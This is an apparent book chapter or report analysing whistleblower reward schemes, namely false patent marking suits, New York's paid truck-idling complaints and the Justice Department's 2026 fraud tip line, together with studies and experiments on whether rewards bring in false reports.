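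## Rewards open to anyone: false patent marking, idling trucks and the 2026 fraud tip line

Data miners who sue over pandemic loans have to infer fraud from a suspicious number, but other reward schemes have paid outsiders for violations that anyone can see. Until 2011, Americans could sue companies for printing out-of-date patent numbers on their products. New York City pays people who film trucks idling at the kerb. In October 2026 the Justice Department began offering the public up to $30,000 for tips about fraud. These schemes are the best evidence for critics of rewards, because they did draw a great many reports. But most of the patent suits and idling complaints seem to have described real violations, so screening out false reports would have done little to reduce the volume.

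### Expired patents on cup lids

Companies mark products with patent numbers to warn rivals not to copy them. A false number can scare off a competitor who is free to make the same product. Since 1842, American law has therefore penalised anyone who marks an unpatented product as patented to deceive the public. By 2009 the fine was up to $500 "for every such offense". Anyone could sue for it and keep half, even if they weren't a competitor, customer or employee.

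Many courts treated a whole run of identical labels as one offence, so a suit was worth at most $250 to the person who brought it. In *Forest Group v. Bon Tool*, a dispute between two sellers of stilts for construction workers, the trial judge fined Forest $500 for a single decision to mark its stilts with a patent that did not cover them. In December 2009 the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, ruled that the law required a separate fine for each falsely marked article.

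A company that had sold a million falsely marked bottles now faced a maximum fine of $500 million instead of $500. The appeal judges said a trial court could set the fine for cheap, mass-produced goods at a fraction of a penny each. In the stilts case, the trial judge chose $180 per article, the highest price Forest had charged, for a total of $6,840. But companies could not know in advance what a judge would choose, so relators could threaten them with the maximum.

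Solo Cup, which makes disposable cups, faced the largest potential fine. Matthew Pequignot, a patent lawyer, sued over more than 21 billion lids marked with expired patents. At $500 each, the maximum fine was over $10 trillion, half of which would have gone to Pequignot. In June 2010 the Federal Circuit agreed that a product is unpatented once its patent expires, so the labels were false. Pequignot still lost, because Solo had not meant to deceive anyone. The patent numbers were part of the moulds, which were expensive to replace, and Solo had followed its lawyers' advice to change the numbers as the moulds wore out.

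Finding such a case took little work. A relator could walk round a shop, note the patent numbers on the packaging and check them in a free database. The relator could then reuse the same complaint for the next suit, changing the product and the defendant. These suits were rare before the stilts ruling. Relators filed hundreds in 2010, and the total had probably reached about a thousand by the time Congress intervened.

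The House Judiciary Committee's 2011 report on the bill that ended the bounty cited a survey in which a large majority of the suits concerned valid patents that had covered the product and then expired. The committee said that companies almost never faced such suits for making up a patent to scare off competitors, which is the conduct one might expect the law to target. Most of the claims were therefore right that the label was out of date, though many had weak evidence of intent to deceive. These outdated labels did little harm, because a competitor can look up an expiry date as easily as the person suing can. Some small firms may not know how, so there is some harm, but hardly enough to justify a fine for every lid.

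Relators could profit from these suits even when their evidence of intent was weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company would have to spend $200,000 to win at trial. Settling for $40,000 would be cheaper even if the company was certain to win, and the relator would get $20,000 for a few days' work. In March 2011 the Federal Circuit made such suits harder to bring by applying Rule 9(b), which requires plaintiffs to plead fraud in detail. In a case about bottles of motor oil, it held that asserting that a sophisticated company must have known its patent had expired was not enough.

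Six months later, in September 2011, Congress passed the America Invents Act, which lets only the government sue for the fine. A private plaintiff must have suffered a competitive injury and can recover only compensation for it. The Act also made it lawful to leave an expired patent number on a product that the patent once covered. These changes applied to pending cases and ended most of them.

Congress changed both who could sue and what counted as a violation. Changing only the definition of a violation would have removed most of the suits and kept a reward for exposing claims to patents that never existed. Because Congress also abolished the bounty, the few outsiders who might have looked for such claims lost their incentive to do so.

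### Three minutes of video

In New York City, a truck or bus may generally idle for no more than three minutes, or one minute beside a school or park. Anyone can report a vehicle that idles longer and claim a share of the fine. The city's Department of Environmental Protection (DEP) asks for the licence plate, the company's name and a time-stamped video in which the engine can be heard or its exhaust seen. The filer uploads this within 90 days and ticks a box acknowledging that a false statement is a crime. At least two people, one of them a supervisor, review each submission, according to DEP's *Citizens Air Complaint Program*.

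If the department issues a summons and the city's administrative court upholds it, the filer gets 25 percent of the fine, but only after the company pays. If the department takes no action, the filer can bring the case personally for 50 percent of the fine. Fines range from $350 for a first violation to $2,000 for repeated ones, so a 25 percent share is between $87.50 and $500.

| Year | Citizen complaints | Change on the year before |
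|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9,070 | |
| 2020 | 9,569 | up 6% |
| 2021 | 12,267 | up 28% |
| 2022 | 48,979 | up 299% |
| 2023 | 82,615 | up 69% |
| 2024 | about 124,000 | up 50% |

The figures up to 2022 come from the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Adams Calls Out Worst Truck Idling Offenders* (2023), the 2023 total from NYC DEP's *Local Law 58 Air Report Data 2023*, and the latest from WDEF's *NYC Citizens Earn Nearly $1M Each Reporting Idling Vehicles, Prompting Reform Efforts*. The growth has continued in 2026, with 62,680 complaints by 21 May, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mamdani Administration Recovers More Than $9 Million in Unpaid Amazon Idling Fines* (2026). At that pace, the city would receive about 160,000 for the year.

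Residents can also report idling to the city's 311 helpline, which pays nothing and doesn't require a video. It received 10,000 idling complaints in 2023, about an eighth as many as the paid channel. Some people who film trucks for money would have called 311 without the reward, but few would have done it thousands of times. The reward clearly raised the number of reports, but it doesn't explain when they surged, because the filer's share had stayed the same since 2018. More people had heard about the reward, and in October 2022 the department made filing a little easier by replacing a compulsory signed statement with the tick box.

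### Were the complaints false?

Rohit Aggarwala, then New York City's environment commissioner, told the City Council in September 2024 that very few idling complaints were false, according to citymeetings.nyc's summary of the hearing, *Committee on Environmental Protection, Resiliency and Waterfronts* (2024). He was arguing for tighter rules at the time, so he had reason to mention false complaints if there were many.

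The commissioner also said that 95 percent of the cases the department took to the administrative court in 2023 ended in a violation. Reports such as Newser's *New Yorkers Are Cashing In By Filming Tailpipes* wrongly applied that figure to all complaints, but the department reviews complaints before it takes any to court. It issued 72,053 idling summonses in 2023, including some that came from 311 calls, according to NYC DEP's *Local Law 58 Annual Report Calendar Year 2023*. That is about 87 summonses for every 100 citizen complaints received that year, or about 83 violations if the court upheld 95 percent of them. The true share is uncertain because of the 311 calls and because some summonses began with complaints from the year before, but it is still far higher than anything the SEC or the tax service can show for its tips.

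Some of the failed complaints were probably true. A video lasting exactly three minutes isn't enough, because the law allows three minutes of idling. A refrigerated truck may run its engine to keep food cold, and a filer on the pavement might not know which engine is running. The department calls any submission without a time-stamped video "frivolous", even if the truck idled for an hour. Under the definitions used for tips elsewhere, such a complaint would usually be unactionable.

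The city prosecuted several filers over allegedly false reports, including Kroll-Zaidi, who spent thousands of dollars on his defence. Streetsblog NYC's *Wednesday's Headlines* (2024) gives his explanation that he hadn't noticed the driver switch off the engine. If that is right, his report was an honest mistake. He believes the department was trying to get rid of certain people, which it denies.

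One filer quoted by The Midtown Gazette (2024) gave a good reason to expect few fake reports: "It's less work to go find an extra idler than to fake a submission." Honest reports take little effort in midtown Manhattan because idling trucks are common, whereas someone who wants to report accounting fraud can't just go out and find a case.

### What accurate complaints cost the city

By the 2024 hearing, the department could process about five times as many complaints as before, but it was receiving nearly ten times as many. Processing times had almost doubled, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Growth and challenges of the Citizens Air Complaint Program* (2024). An inspector has to watch every video. Having two reviewers watch each of 124,000 three-minute videos in full would take 12,400 hours, about what seven employees work in a year. Checking plates, writing summonses and defending them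 in court would take more time.

By March 2025 the programme was taking up 94 percent of administrative staff time and 65 percent of inspectors' time in the department's air and noise division. citymeetings.nyc's *Air, noise, and hazardous materials enforcement* (2025) quotes Aggarwala as saying this was a key reason the city couldn't put up more noise cameras or do more about dust and noise from building sites.

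This is close to the harm that critics of rewards predict, except that true reports caused it. An agency with a fixed number of staff can spend so much time on accurate complaints about small violations that it neglects serious work, and getting better at detecting false reports wouldn't prevent that.

But the department's performance figures are less alarming. In the year to June 2025, it responded within seven days to 98 percent of ordinary air complaints and 98 percent of noise complaints that did not require entry to a building, according to NYC DEP. Over four years, the average time to close a noise complaint rose from 3.2 days to 5.7, still within the seven-day target, while the number of noise complaints grew by a quarter. The department was still answering other people's complaints. If the commissioner was right, the damage was to projects it never began, which response times don't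 measure.

The commissioner also objected to where the complaints came from. In 2023, 68 percent concerned Manhattan and only about 1 percent the Bronx, where some neighbourhoods have the city's highest rates of hospital admission for breathing problems linked to air pollution. The more time inspectors spend on Manhattan videos, the less they have for those neighbourhoods. But 62 percent of unpaid 311 complaints also came from Manhattan, and 4 percent from the Bronx, so the reward explains only part of the imbalance.

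Fine revenue is a poor measure of the programme's success. The city imposed about $38 million in idling fines in 2023 but had collected only about $30 million since 2018, and Aggarwala told the council that the city's goal was less pollution, not more fines. Drivers who switch off their engines after a fine make the air slightly cleaner, but nobody has measured how much of the improvement in New York's air came from citizen reports.

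### A few filers and the rules the city wanted

More than 2,500 people had taken part by September 2024. Most seemed to want cleaner air, according to the commissioner's testimony in citymeetings.nyc's *Discussion of proposed legislation and recommendations* (2024), but a small group had turned reporting into what one of them called a "lucrative side hustle". Early on, only about 20 people reported regularly, according to Jalopnik's *Bounty Hunters Seek Out Idling Trucks In NYC*.

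The highest earner has received $895,737 and the next $748,825, WDEF reports. At the minimum reward of $87.50 per complaint, the top sum would take more than 10,000 successful complaints, or a few thousand with larger fines and cases the filer brought personally. New York's biggest filers have mostly supplied the evidence the city asked for. The two people who dominate the SEC's tips have filed on a similar scale, but nobody has reported what they found.

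The commissioner worried less about the honesty of people who report idling trucks than about their influence. The commissioner thought the law had created a lobby that profits when the city issues more summonses, whether or not the air improves.

In 2024 the council considered a bill, Intro 941, that would have halved the filers' percentages and let the city discipline them under a code of conduct covering faked evidence and harassment of city staff or drivers. The council also discussed capping what one person could earn and making people file within five days, so that companies heard of violations soon enough to defend themselves or change their behavior. Opponents said the power to disqualify people would "chill" reporting, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Council Bill Could Chill Citizen Reporting That Dramatically Boosted Idling Enforcement* (2024).

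The department preferred a flat payment of $100, or $150 when the filer brings the case. That would have raised the ordinary payment on the smallest fine from $87.50 to $100 and cut it on the largest from $500 to $100. It would have done little to discourage people from reporting first violations, but it would have removed the extra money for catching repeat offenders. To deal with repeat offenders, the department wanted fines of up to $10,000 for companies with many violations. It also backed a provision to encourage companies to fit anti-idling devices, which would cut pollution wherever a truck went.

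The bill stalled, and intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 941* (2024) lists it as laid over in committee. The city has made smaller changes. Streetsblog NYC's *DEP Will Make Idling Complaint Videos Available Online for Violators* (2024) describes one, which lets accused companies watch the videos online in the hope that fewer will contest the summons.

Companies' reluctance to pay also causes delays. By March 2026 Amazon had paid $5,400 towards 5,268 violations, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Amazon owes nearly 10 million unpaid fines for idling* (2026), and the city didn't recover more than $9 million from it until May. A watchdog found that other companies avoid fines by repeatedly rescheduling their hearings (Meyer (2026), in *Watchdog*). Truckers, who call the filers bounty hunters, have sued the city over the idling law, as Guthrie (2026) reports in *TANY leads lawsuit against New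 York City's idling law*. Filers have to wait for their money in all these cases, but the delay evidently hasn't deterred them.

### The Justice Department's fraud tip line

On 20 October 2026 the Justice Department launched the Fraud Whistleblower Incentive Program, or WHIP. It pays $10,000 to $30,000 for information that leads to criminal charges, even if no one is convicted and no money is recovered. The information must concern health care fraud or fraud against benefits and programmes run by certain federal departments, such as food assistance, unemployment pay and student aid. The Justice Department is particularly interested in tips about hospices, home health care, day care and services for people with special needs.

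The Justice Department's *Whistleblower Rewards Program* (2026) requires senders to come forward voluntarily, provide truthful, complete and original information in writing, and cooperate fully. People who took an active part in the fraud can't be paid. None of these basic criteria requires a sender to have worked for the accused. Colin McDonald, who runs the department's fraud division, says the department wants to "enlist the public".

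Four days after the launch, McDonald said the tip line had already received "thousands of tips", Fox News reported (Bacall (2026), in *DOJ flooded with thousands of fraud tips after cash incentive launch*). McDonald meant this as a sign of success and didn't say how many of the tips were good. The department doesn't appear to have published later figures on the number or quality of tips.

Newspaper accounts of a flood of joke tips don't fill the gap. *Trump DOJ's Fraud Snitch Scheme Instantly Backfires* (Latchem, 2026) describes Americans "bombarding" the scheme with demands to investigate President Trump, but its examples are replies to the department on social media, and nobody has shown that the people who posted them also filled in the form. If they did, a reader could reject most of their tips in seconds. A plausible report about a day care centre that looks empty would take far longer,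 because somebody would have to compare the centre's attendance records with its bills.

The programme has $25 million in Treasury funding. If all of it went to rewards, it would pay for about 830 tips at the top rate or 2,500 at the bottom rate. The programme may have received more tips in its first week alone than it could reward, though White House publicity probably made that week unusually busy.

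### Paying before the case ends

The department argues for early payment because whistleblowers need speed and certainty. Most schemes pay only after the whole case has ended, including forfeitures and appeals (Justice Department, 2026). Under WHIP, a whistleblower knows the range of the reward from the start and can still claim a larger reward elsewhere if the case brings in a lot of money.

This makes most sense for people who have modest pay and can't easily wait. A home care aide who could soon find similar work might risk a job for $30,000, but the employee in Casey and Niblett's example, with $250,000 to lose, would not. Outsiders risk so little that even a slim chance of payment may be enough to make them report. The small reward may therefore attract many outsiders and low-paid insiders, but few senior employees.

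Paying before a court has tested the case removes one check on tips. But a sender with only a hunch still earns nothing unless prosecutors find enough evidence to bring charges, and that check matters most for workload. If the case later fails, the department loses at most $30,000 on the reward, although an innocent defendant may have suffered far more.

The administration described the terms inconsistently. Trump promised a 1 percent commission, which would exceed $30,000 only if the sum involved was above $3 million. A White House official told Fox News that a tip must lead to a conviction or significant enforcement action, but under the department's own rules, charges are enough. When a reporter asked Trump why 1 percent was better than the much larger shares under the False Claims Act, he answered that people would make millions, according to Raw Story's *Rough start for Trump's fraud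 hotline as it 'instantly backfires'* (2026). On a recovery of $3 million, a whistleblower whose False Claims Act suit the government joined would normally receive at least $450,000.

Edward Baker accepts in *The Joker's Wild* (2026) that slow payment is a real problem for whistleblowers, but he argues that WHIP largely duplicates older schemes. He wrote the piece for Justice Connection, a network of former Justice Department staff. He thinks the closest match is the department's corporate whistleblower programme, which began in August 2024 and also covers health care fraud. That programme targets companies and pays only from forfeitures above $1 million, but Baker doubts that these limits matter much because he thinks prosecutors should concentrate on the largest frauds anyway. The False Claims Act also covers much of the same ground.

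The programmes overlap for large frauds but not for small ones. Suppose a day care owner bills the government $300,000 for the care of children who don't exist. The corporate programme would pay nothing, and a lawyer working for a share of the award would probably refuse to file a False Claims Act suit. WHIP could pay the employee who kept the register. This gap, which Baker plays down, is the best reason for having WHIP, provided the department is willing to prosecute small cases. It also explains why WHIP should expect so many tips, because small frauds are much more common than large ones.

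The corporate programme can pay up to $50 million, over 1,600 times WHIP's maximum. That is the total of 30 percent of the first $100 million forfeited and 5 percent of further sums up to $500 million, the limits given in Reed Smith's *DOJ launches new program to reward corporate whistleblowers*. If large rewards caused floods of tips, the corporate programme should have had the worse flood. The department doesn't appear to publish regular tip counts for either programme, so nobody outside it can properly compare them.

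### Violations that anyone can see

| Scheme | What a sender needs | Payment | What arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| False patent marking, until 2011 | A product with an out-of-date patent number, and a lawsuit | Half of a fine of up to $500 per article | Mostly accurate claims about expired patents |
| New York idling complaints | Just over three minutes of video | 25% of the fine, or 50% if the filer brings the case | Mostly valid complaints |
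| WHIP | A web form and original information | $10,000 to $30,000 once the charges are public | Thousands of tips in days, of unknown quality |

All three schemes make reporting easy, and none restricts it to insiders. The evidence of false marking and idling is in plain view, and one person can repeat the same search indefinitely. But a passer-by who reports an empty day care centre to WHIP can't see the bills it sends to the government. This puts outsiders in much the same position as data miners, and WHIP's false alarm rate could easily be higher than New York's.

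The payments also take little account of harm. A filer in New York earns the same from a first-time offender whether the truck idled beside an asthma clinic or on an empty street. A patent relator could claim as much for a harmless expired patent number as for a made-up one. WHIP's narrow range of payments leaves little room to pay more for exposing a fraud a hundred times larger. People who file for money therefore have good reason to look for the violations that are easiest to find. Software bug bounties give outsiders a similar incentive when they pay for minor flaws.

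Fewer people can make good reports about secret wrongdoing inside a company than about public violations. If five people know about a false set of accounts, at most five can report it from direct knowledge, however large the reward. An agency that receives 500 tips about those accounts can be fairly sure that most came from people without direct knowledge, and it can ask each person how they know. New York couldn't reduce its workload of idling complaints by asking this, because nearly every filer had direct knowledge of the violation.

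A minimum size for cases would have reduced the excess in the first two schemes more than a penalty for lying would. New York could, for instance, pay only for reports about companies with several earlier violations, and Congress could have limited the patent bounty to labels that had misled a competitor. WHIP deliberately omits the corporate programme's $1 million threshold. That opens it to people who know about small frauds, but its staff will have to separate their tips from those of people who have only noticed something odd at a day care centre.

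## Experiments and statistical studies on rewards and false reports

Agencies cannot observe how many tips they would have received without a reward, so researchers have tried to isolate the effect of rewards by comparing industries and courts where the rewards differ, modelling the choice a potential informant faces, and letting students file true and false reports in a laboratory. They have found little sign that larger rewards mainly attract weak cases. But almost none of this work covers the tips that agencies close, which is where a flood of frivolous tips would show up.

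### Do larger rewards attract weaker cases?

The US government pays for a great deal of health care, so employees in that industry can often bring qui tam suits, while employees in most other industries cannot. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales 2007; journal version 2010) uses this difference to test the effect of rewards, drawing on frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Excluding frauds that a company's own management or board revealed, employees exposed 7 of the 17 in health care (41 percent) and 19 of the 135 elsewhere (14 percent). The gap remained after the researchers allowed for regulation and for how hierarchical each industry was.

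They also checked whether health care had more frivolous suits, but their measure has little to do with whistleblowers. They took 501 class actions that shareholders had filed against companies and counted a suit as frivolous if a court dismissed it or the company settled it for less than $3 million. By this measure, health care had a smaller share of frivolous suits than other industries. The 2007 summary concludes that rewards help to detect fraud "without increasing frivolous suits".

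The test could easily miss a rise in false reports. A nurse's baseless report to the Justice Department would count only if shareholders then sued the hospital company, and a baseless qui tam suit wouldn't count. The test would also count a sound shareholder suit over a small fraud as frivolous if the company settled it for a small sum.

The sample is also small. A prepublication version of the paper puts the frivolous share at 36.7 percent in health care and 57.8 percent elsewhere. But the same table lists 13 of 30 health care suits as frivolous, which is 43 percent. That narrows the gap to 14 percentage points, which could well be chance with only 30 health care suits.

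*Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) examines the whistleblowers' own suits, which is a much better test. It draws on a list of 5,138 qui tam suits filed between 1994 and 2012, including many that the government declined to join. The legal scholar David Engstrom had obtained the list from the Justice Department, and he found no sign that a few professional relators dominated the suits of that period.

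Dey and colleagues relied on the fact that federal appeals courts sometimes interpret the same law differently. There are 94 federal trial courts, grouped into 12 regions called circuits, and each must follow the appeals court for its own circuit. The researchers identified three rulings that made qui tam suits more rewarding in one circuit but not in the others:

- In 1994 the Ninth Circuit ruled that the Justice Department could not veto a settlement in a suit it had declined to join.
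- In 2002 the Eighth Circuit ruled that damages could exceed the amount in the relator's original complaint.
- In a case appealed in 2007, according to the paper, the Seventh Circuit accepted penalties far larger than the damages. The decision the paper cites is a trial court's, however, and that alone would not bind other courts.

They compared the change in the affected courts with the change in other courts over the same years. For example, if suits rose by 10 percent in the affected courts and 3 percent elsewhere, they would attribute an increase of about 7 percent to the ruling.

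| Outcome | Average court | Estimated effect of stronger incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Qui tam suits per year | 2.88 | up 6.9% |
| Length of the government's investigation | 409 days | up 36.5% |
| Share of suits the government joined | | up 3.2% |
| Share of suits settled | 18.5% | up 3% |

The effect on the number of suits is modest, about one extra suit per court every five years. It is unclear from the paper whether the last two increases are percentages or percentage points. Either way, the success rate rose along with the number of suits.

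Suppose the affected courts received 107 suits instead of 100, and that 18.5 of the original 100 would have settled. If the settled share rose by 3 percentage points, to 21.5 percent, 23 suits would settle, or 4.5 more. If the share rose by 3 percent of its former level, 20.4 suits would settle, or about 2 more. The 7 added suits would have a settlement rate of about 65 percent in the first calculation and 27 percent in the second, so they look no worse than the rest.

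A success rate of 65 percent is implausibly high, though, and the rulings may have changed the outcomes of suits that people would have filed anyway. After the Ninth Circuit's decision, the Justice Department could no longer block a settlement in a suit it had declined to join, so some weak suits may have settled that would previously have continued or been dismissed. The researchers also point out that the department had a new reason to join suits in that circuit, because joining let it keep control over the settlements. Both measures of quality could therefore have risen even if the suits were no better.

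The researchers checked whether the department had begun to work harder in the affected courts. They looked at the fraud suits it files on its own, without a relator, and found much smaller effects. This is some evidence against that explanation, but it can't rule out an effect of the settlement rule, since those suits have no relator to make a deal with the defendant.

Another problem is that the average of 2.88 suits a year includes every court in every year, and some courts probably received no suits in some years. If the paper counts those years as having 0 percent of suits settled and investigations of 0 days, a few extra suits would raise the average settlement rate and the average investigation length, whatever the quality of the suits.

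Dey and colleagues interpret the longer investigations as a sign of better information, because the department spends more time on suits it later joins. But a confused complaint can also take a long time to understand. About 2,500 suits from the period were still sealed and are missing from the data, and nobody outside the government knows whether they were better or worse than the others.

Fewer than 30 percent of the qui tam suits ended in a settlement, so the study does not show that most are sound. In an earlier version of the paper, Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2019) wrote that a similar figure raised the concern that rewards "trigger many meritless allegations". The final version still says that most suits lack merit or strong enough evidence, but it emphasises that larger rewards did not make matters worse. Both can be true, because a scheme may attract mostly unsuccessful suits at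 any level of reward, and raising the reward may not change their share.

Nguyen and Perez (2018) studied state versions of the False Claims Act, which vary in how strongly they encourage people to sue over fraud against Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. They found that stronger incentives did not increase the number of qui tam suits or change their quality, but did lead government agencies to pursue fewer civil cases of their own. Dey and colleagues found that stronger incentives brought more suits, though they did not find that quality fell either. One possible reason for the different results is that relators could already sue under the federal law, so a state law may have added little to the reward they expected.

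Dey and colleagues also tested whether rewards lead employees to bypass their employers. In suits by employees, the share who had first reported the problem internally did not fall when the incentives grew. The estimate is fairly precise, ranging from a fall of 1.5 percentage points to a rise of 3.3. Employees who went straight to the authorities did not bring weaker suits. About 30 percent of their suits settled, compared with 25 percent for employees who had first reported internally.

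### When a liar would file

Buccirossi and colleagues model an employee who knows whether the firm has broken the law and decides whether to report it. The employee weighs the reward against the cost and the penalty, much as in the filing formula given earlier. They add a court that sometimes clears a guilty firm and sometimes convicts an innocent one on a false report. A liar therefore has some chance of collecting the reward, and that chance depends on the court's accuracy.

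Suppose, with invented numbers, that any employee who reports a firm loses $200,000 through retaliation. Suppose also that accurate courts convict 80 percent of guilty firms and 10 percent of innocent ones, while inaccurate courts convict 60 percent of guilty firms and 40 percent of innocent ones.

| | Accurate courts | Poor courts |
|---|---|---|
| Honest employee files if the reward exceeds | $250,000 | $333,000 |
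| Liar files if the reward exceeds | $2 million | $500,000 |
| Penalty needed to deter a liar when the reward is $2.5 million | $56,000 | $1.33 million |

The first two rows assume no penalty for a failed report. With accurate courts, the scheme can then offer anything between $250,000 and $2 million and still attract reports only from honest employees. With poor courts, the range is much narrower. Offering more than the upper limit requires a penalty for failed reports, and with poor courts that penalty soon exceeds what an ordinary employee could pay. Buccirossi and colleagues conclude that schemes with large rewards need criminal sanctions for lying, and that countries with unreliable courts shouldn't adopt such schemes.

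In this example, retaliation deters liars as well as honest employees. An outsider who faces neither retaliation nor a penalty would gain from a false report, however small the reward. Even the accurate courts would have to impose a penalty of about $278,000 to deter that outsider from lying for a $2.5 million reward.

Courts might respond to paid witnesses by demanding stronger proof. They would then convict fewer innocent firms, which discourages liars, but also clear more guilty ones, which discourages honest employees. In the model, making courts more accurate is the only change that always helps, because it alone reduces both errors.

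False reports also weaken deterrence, because staying within the law no longer fully protects a firm. Suppose employees always file a report, whether or not the firm has broken the law, and the sanction is $20 million. With accurate courts, a guilty firm pays $16 million on average and an innocent one $2 million, so breaking the law costs an extra $14 million. With inaccurate courts, the averages are $12 million and $8 million, so the extra cost is only $4 million. A firm that could make $6 million from fraud would stay honest with accurate courts but not with inaccurate ones.

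In the model in Givati's *A theory of whistleblower rewards* (2016), the best reward does not consistently rise or fall as the risk of false reports grows. A later article, *Of snitches and riches* (2018), adds that a greater chance of a successful false report may call for a larger reward. The deterrence example suggests that if false reports make honesty less worthwhile, the government can restore some of the difference by catching more guilty firms, and it may need to pay more to do so. Beyond some point, though, a larger reward would bring in mostly lies. Givati also finds that paying whistleblowers works better than hiring police officers and investigators when the risk of false reports is small.

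An innocent firm may also pay an employee not to file a false report. Buccirossi and colleagues calculate that the firm would offer at most the sanction multiplied by the chance of a wrongful conviction. With a $20 million sanction and a 10 percent chance, that is $2 million. The companies that settled weak suits over expired patent numbers made a similar calculation, though they worried mainly about legal fees.

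The model leaves out two problems central to the objection. Its employee always knows the truth, so nobody mistakes honest conduct for fraud. Every report leads to a trial, so the agency never has to choose which reports to pursue. The model can show when people will lie for money, but not whether honest mistakes would overwhelm an agency.

### False reports in the laboratory

Researchers rarely learn whether a real report was true, but in a laboratory they can record whether the accused person broke the rules. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) describes a laboratory experiment with 648 participants in Hamburg, nearly all of them students. The experiment offered informants protection from dismissal instead of cash, but someone might also lie to keep a job, since a job is worth money.

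In each of 30 rounds, the participants played in groups of four. The employer could break a rule and gain 50 points at a bystander's expense. The employee chose in advance whether to ask a prosecutor to investigate if the employer broke the rule, and whether to ask if the employer didn't. The prosecutor saw only whether the employee had made a report. An investigation cost the prosecutor points but always revealed the truth. Finally, the employer could fire the employee, unless the employee had protection.

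Half the employees were less productive than the replacement waiting to take their job, so their employers wanted to fire them. If filing a report protected them from being fired, they had a reason to file one even when the employer had done nothing wrong. Nobody faced a penalty for a false report.

The researchers varied when employees received protection. In the table, the paired figures are for less productive employees and then for more productive ones.

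| When the employee gets protection | Report real misconduct | Report when there is none | Share of reports that are true | Reports the prosecutor investigates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 76% / 64% | 23% / 14% | 71% | 93% |
| On filing a report | 97% / 89% | 81% / 38% | 58% | 65% |
| If the prosecutor investigates | 90% / 81% | 72% / 27% | 54% | 79% |
| Only if the investigation finds misconduct | 92% / 80% | 19% / 5% | 76% | 79% |

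Protecting employees as soon as they filed a report led to more true reports, but it increased false ones much more. Less productive employees almost always reported, whether or not there was misconduct to report. Prosecutors became less willing to investigate, and the share of misconduct that went undetected rose from 29 to 38 percent, even though employees were reporting more of it. Employers did not break the rule significantly less often.

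Rewards normally depend on the result of a case, so they most resemble the condition in the last row. In that condition, employees reported real misconduct about as often as when any investigation was enough to protect them, but false reports fell from 72 to 19 percent among less productive employees and from 27 to 5 percent among the rest. This supports the usual defence of reward schemes, that liars have little reason to file if only proven violations earn a reward. Unlike real investigations, however, those in the experiment never made mistakes.

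The prosecutors' behaviour is more worrying. They lost 10 points for investigating a guilty employer and 20 for failing to investigate one. If the employer was innocent, they lost 20 points for investigating and none for leaving the case alone. Investigating therefore lost them fewer points on average only if more than two-thirds of reports were true. Without protection, 71 percent were true, so investigating was just worthwhile. When filing a report was enough to gain protection, only 58 percent were true. A prosecutor who knew that figure and cared only about points would have ignored every report, but the prosecutors still investigated 65 percent of them.

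But when only confirmed misconduct brought protection, 76 percent of reports were true, more than in any other condition in the table. Prosecutors should have investigated every report, but they investigated 79 percent, compared with 93 percent without protection. Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underrate reports when they know the sender can benefit. If agency staff view reward seekers the same way, they could miss sound tips even in a scheme that attracts few bad ones.

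In an earlier version of the paper, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) blamed false reports for reducing the incentive to investigate. In the 2020 version, they say that false reports are only part of the explanation. They also repeated the main comparison with replacements who were no better than the less productive employees, so employers had less reason to fire anyone. False reports were then rare without protection, at 5 or 6 percent, but rose to 61 and 48 percent when filing brought protection. The share of reports that prosecutors investigated fell from 94 to 65 percent, almost the same drop as in the main comparison.

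The false reporting rates probably don't apply to real workplaces. Participants earned an average of 21 euros, including 12 for showing up, and a false report could not damage their careers or lead to a perjury charge. The experiment does show how doubt about reports can lead investigators to ignore good ones. But the prosecutors had time to investigate every report, so it doesn't show what happens when an agency receives more reports than it can investigate.

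Several other experiments paid cash for reports. Buccirossi and colleagues describe Breuer's experiment on tax evasion, in which larger rewards led to more reporting and other participants responded by evading less tax. Stikeleather found that rewards led employees to report more thefts by colleagues. Schmolke and Utikal found that rewards made people much more likely to report wrongdoing, as did Butler, Serra and Spagnolo.

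These results support the claim that money brings in more reports, but they are weak evidence about the quality of those reports. Butler and colleagues, for instance, did not let participants make false claims, as Mechtenberg and colleagues point out. In a proper test, researchers would pay cash, give some participants only ambiguous evidence of wrongdoing, and have investigators choose among more reports than they could handle. The researchers could then measure honest mistakes as well as lies, and count how many sound reports the investigators missed because of these false ones.

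### The tips that researchers cannot see

Agencies keep tips confidential, so researchers mostly study what comes of the successful ones. Andrew Call and three colleagues compared federal enforcement actions for false accounting that involved an employee whistleblower with those that did not. Compliance Week's *Study whistleblowers are even more costly than you thought* describes their data, which combined the enforcement actions with complaints that employees made from 2002 to 2010 to the government agency that handles retaliation against workers. According to Buccirossi and colleagues, cases with a whistleblower started sooner, brought larger financial penalties and longer prison sentences, and were more likely to lead to criminal sanctions.

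This suggests that whistleblowers are useful in the cases that agencies bring. But employees may be more likely to speak up about the worst frauds, which would have led to heavier penalties anyway. Every case in the study ended in enforcement, so the results can't show how many other allegations were baseless.

Suppose an agency receives 1,000 tips a year and brings 20 cases from them. It then introduces a reward, receives 3,000 tips and brings 25 cases of the same average quality. A study of the cases would find that enforcement had risen by a quarter with no loss of quality. But the agency now receives 120 tips for every case it brings, up from 50. The study could not show whether the other 2,975 tips were almost all worthless or included hundreds of sound ones that the agency had no time to investigate.

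Qui tam suits are the main exception, because court records include those that fail. But relators must usually find a lawyer and put together a detailed complaint, so these suits have already been heavily screened. Even if larger rewards don't lower the quality of lawsuits, they could still lower the quality of tips that take twenty minutes to submit. The finding is most useful for designing a scheme that requires about as much effort as a qui tam suit.

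The research therefore covers the objection's five claims very unevenly. The court rulings and the cash experiments support the claim that rewards increase the number of reports, though the study of state laws does not. The data on lawsuits don't support the claim that the added reports are worse, but the Hamburg experiment shows that this can be true when people benefit merely from filing. None of the studies measures the cost of sorting tips or tests whether a real agency misses serious cases because other tips take up its time.

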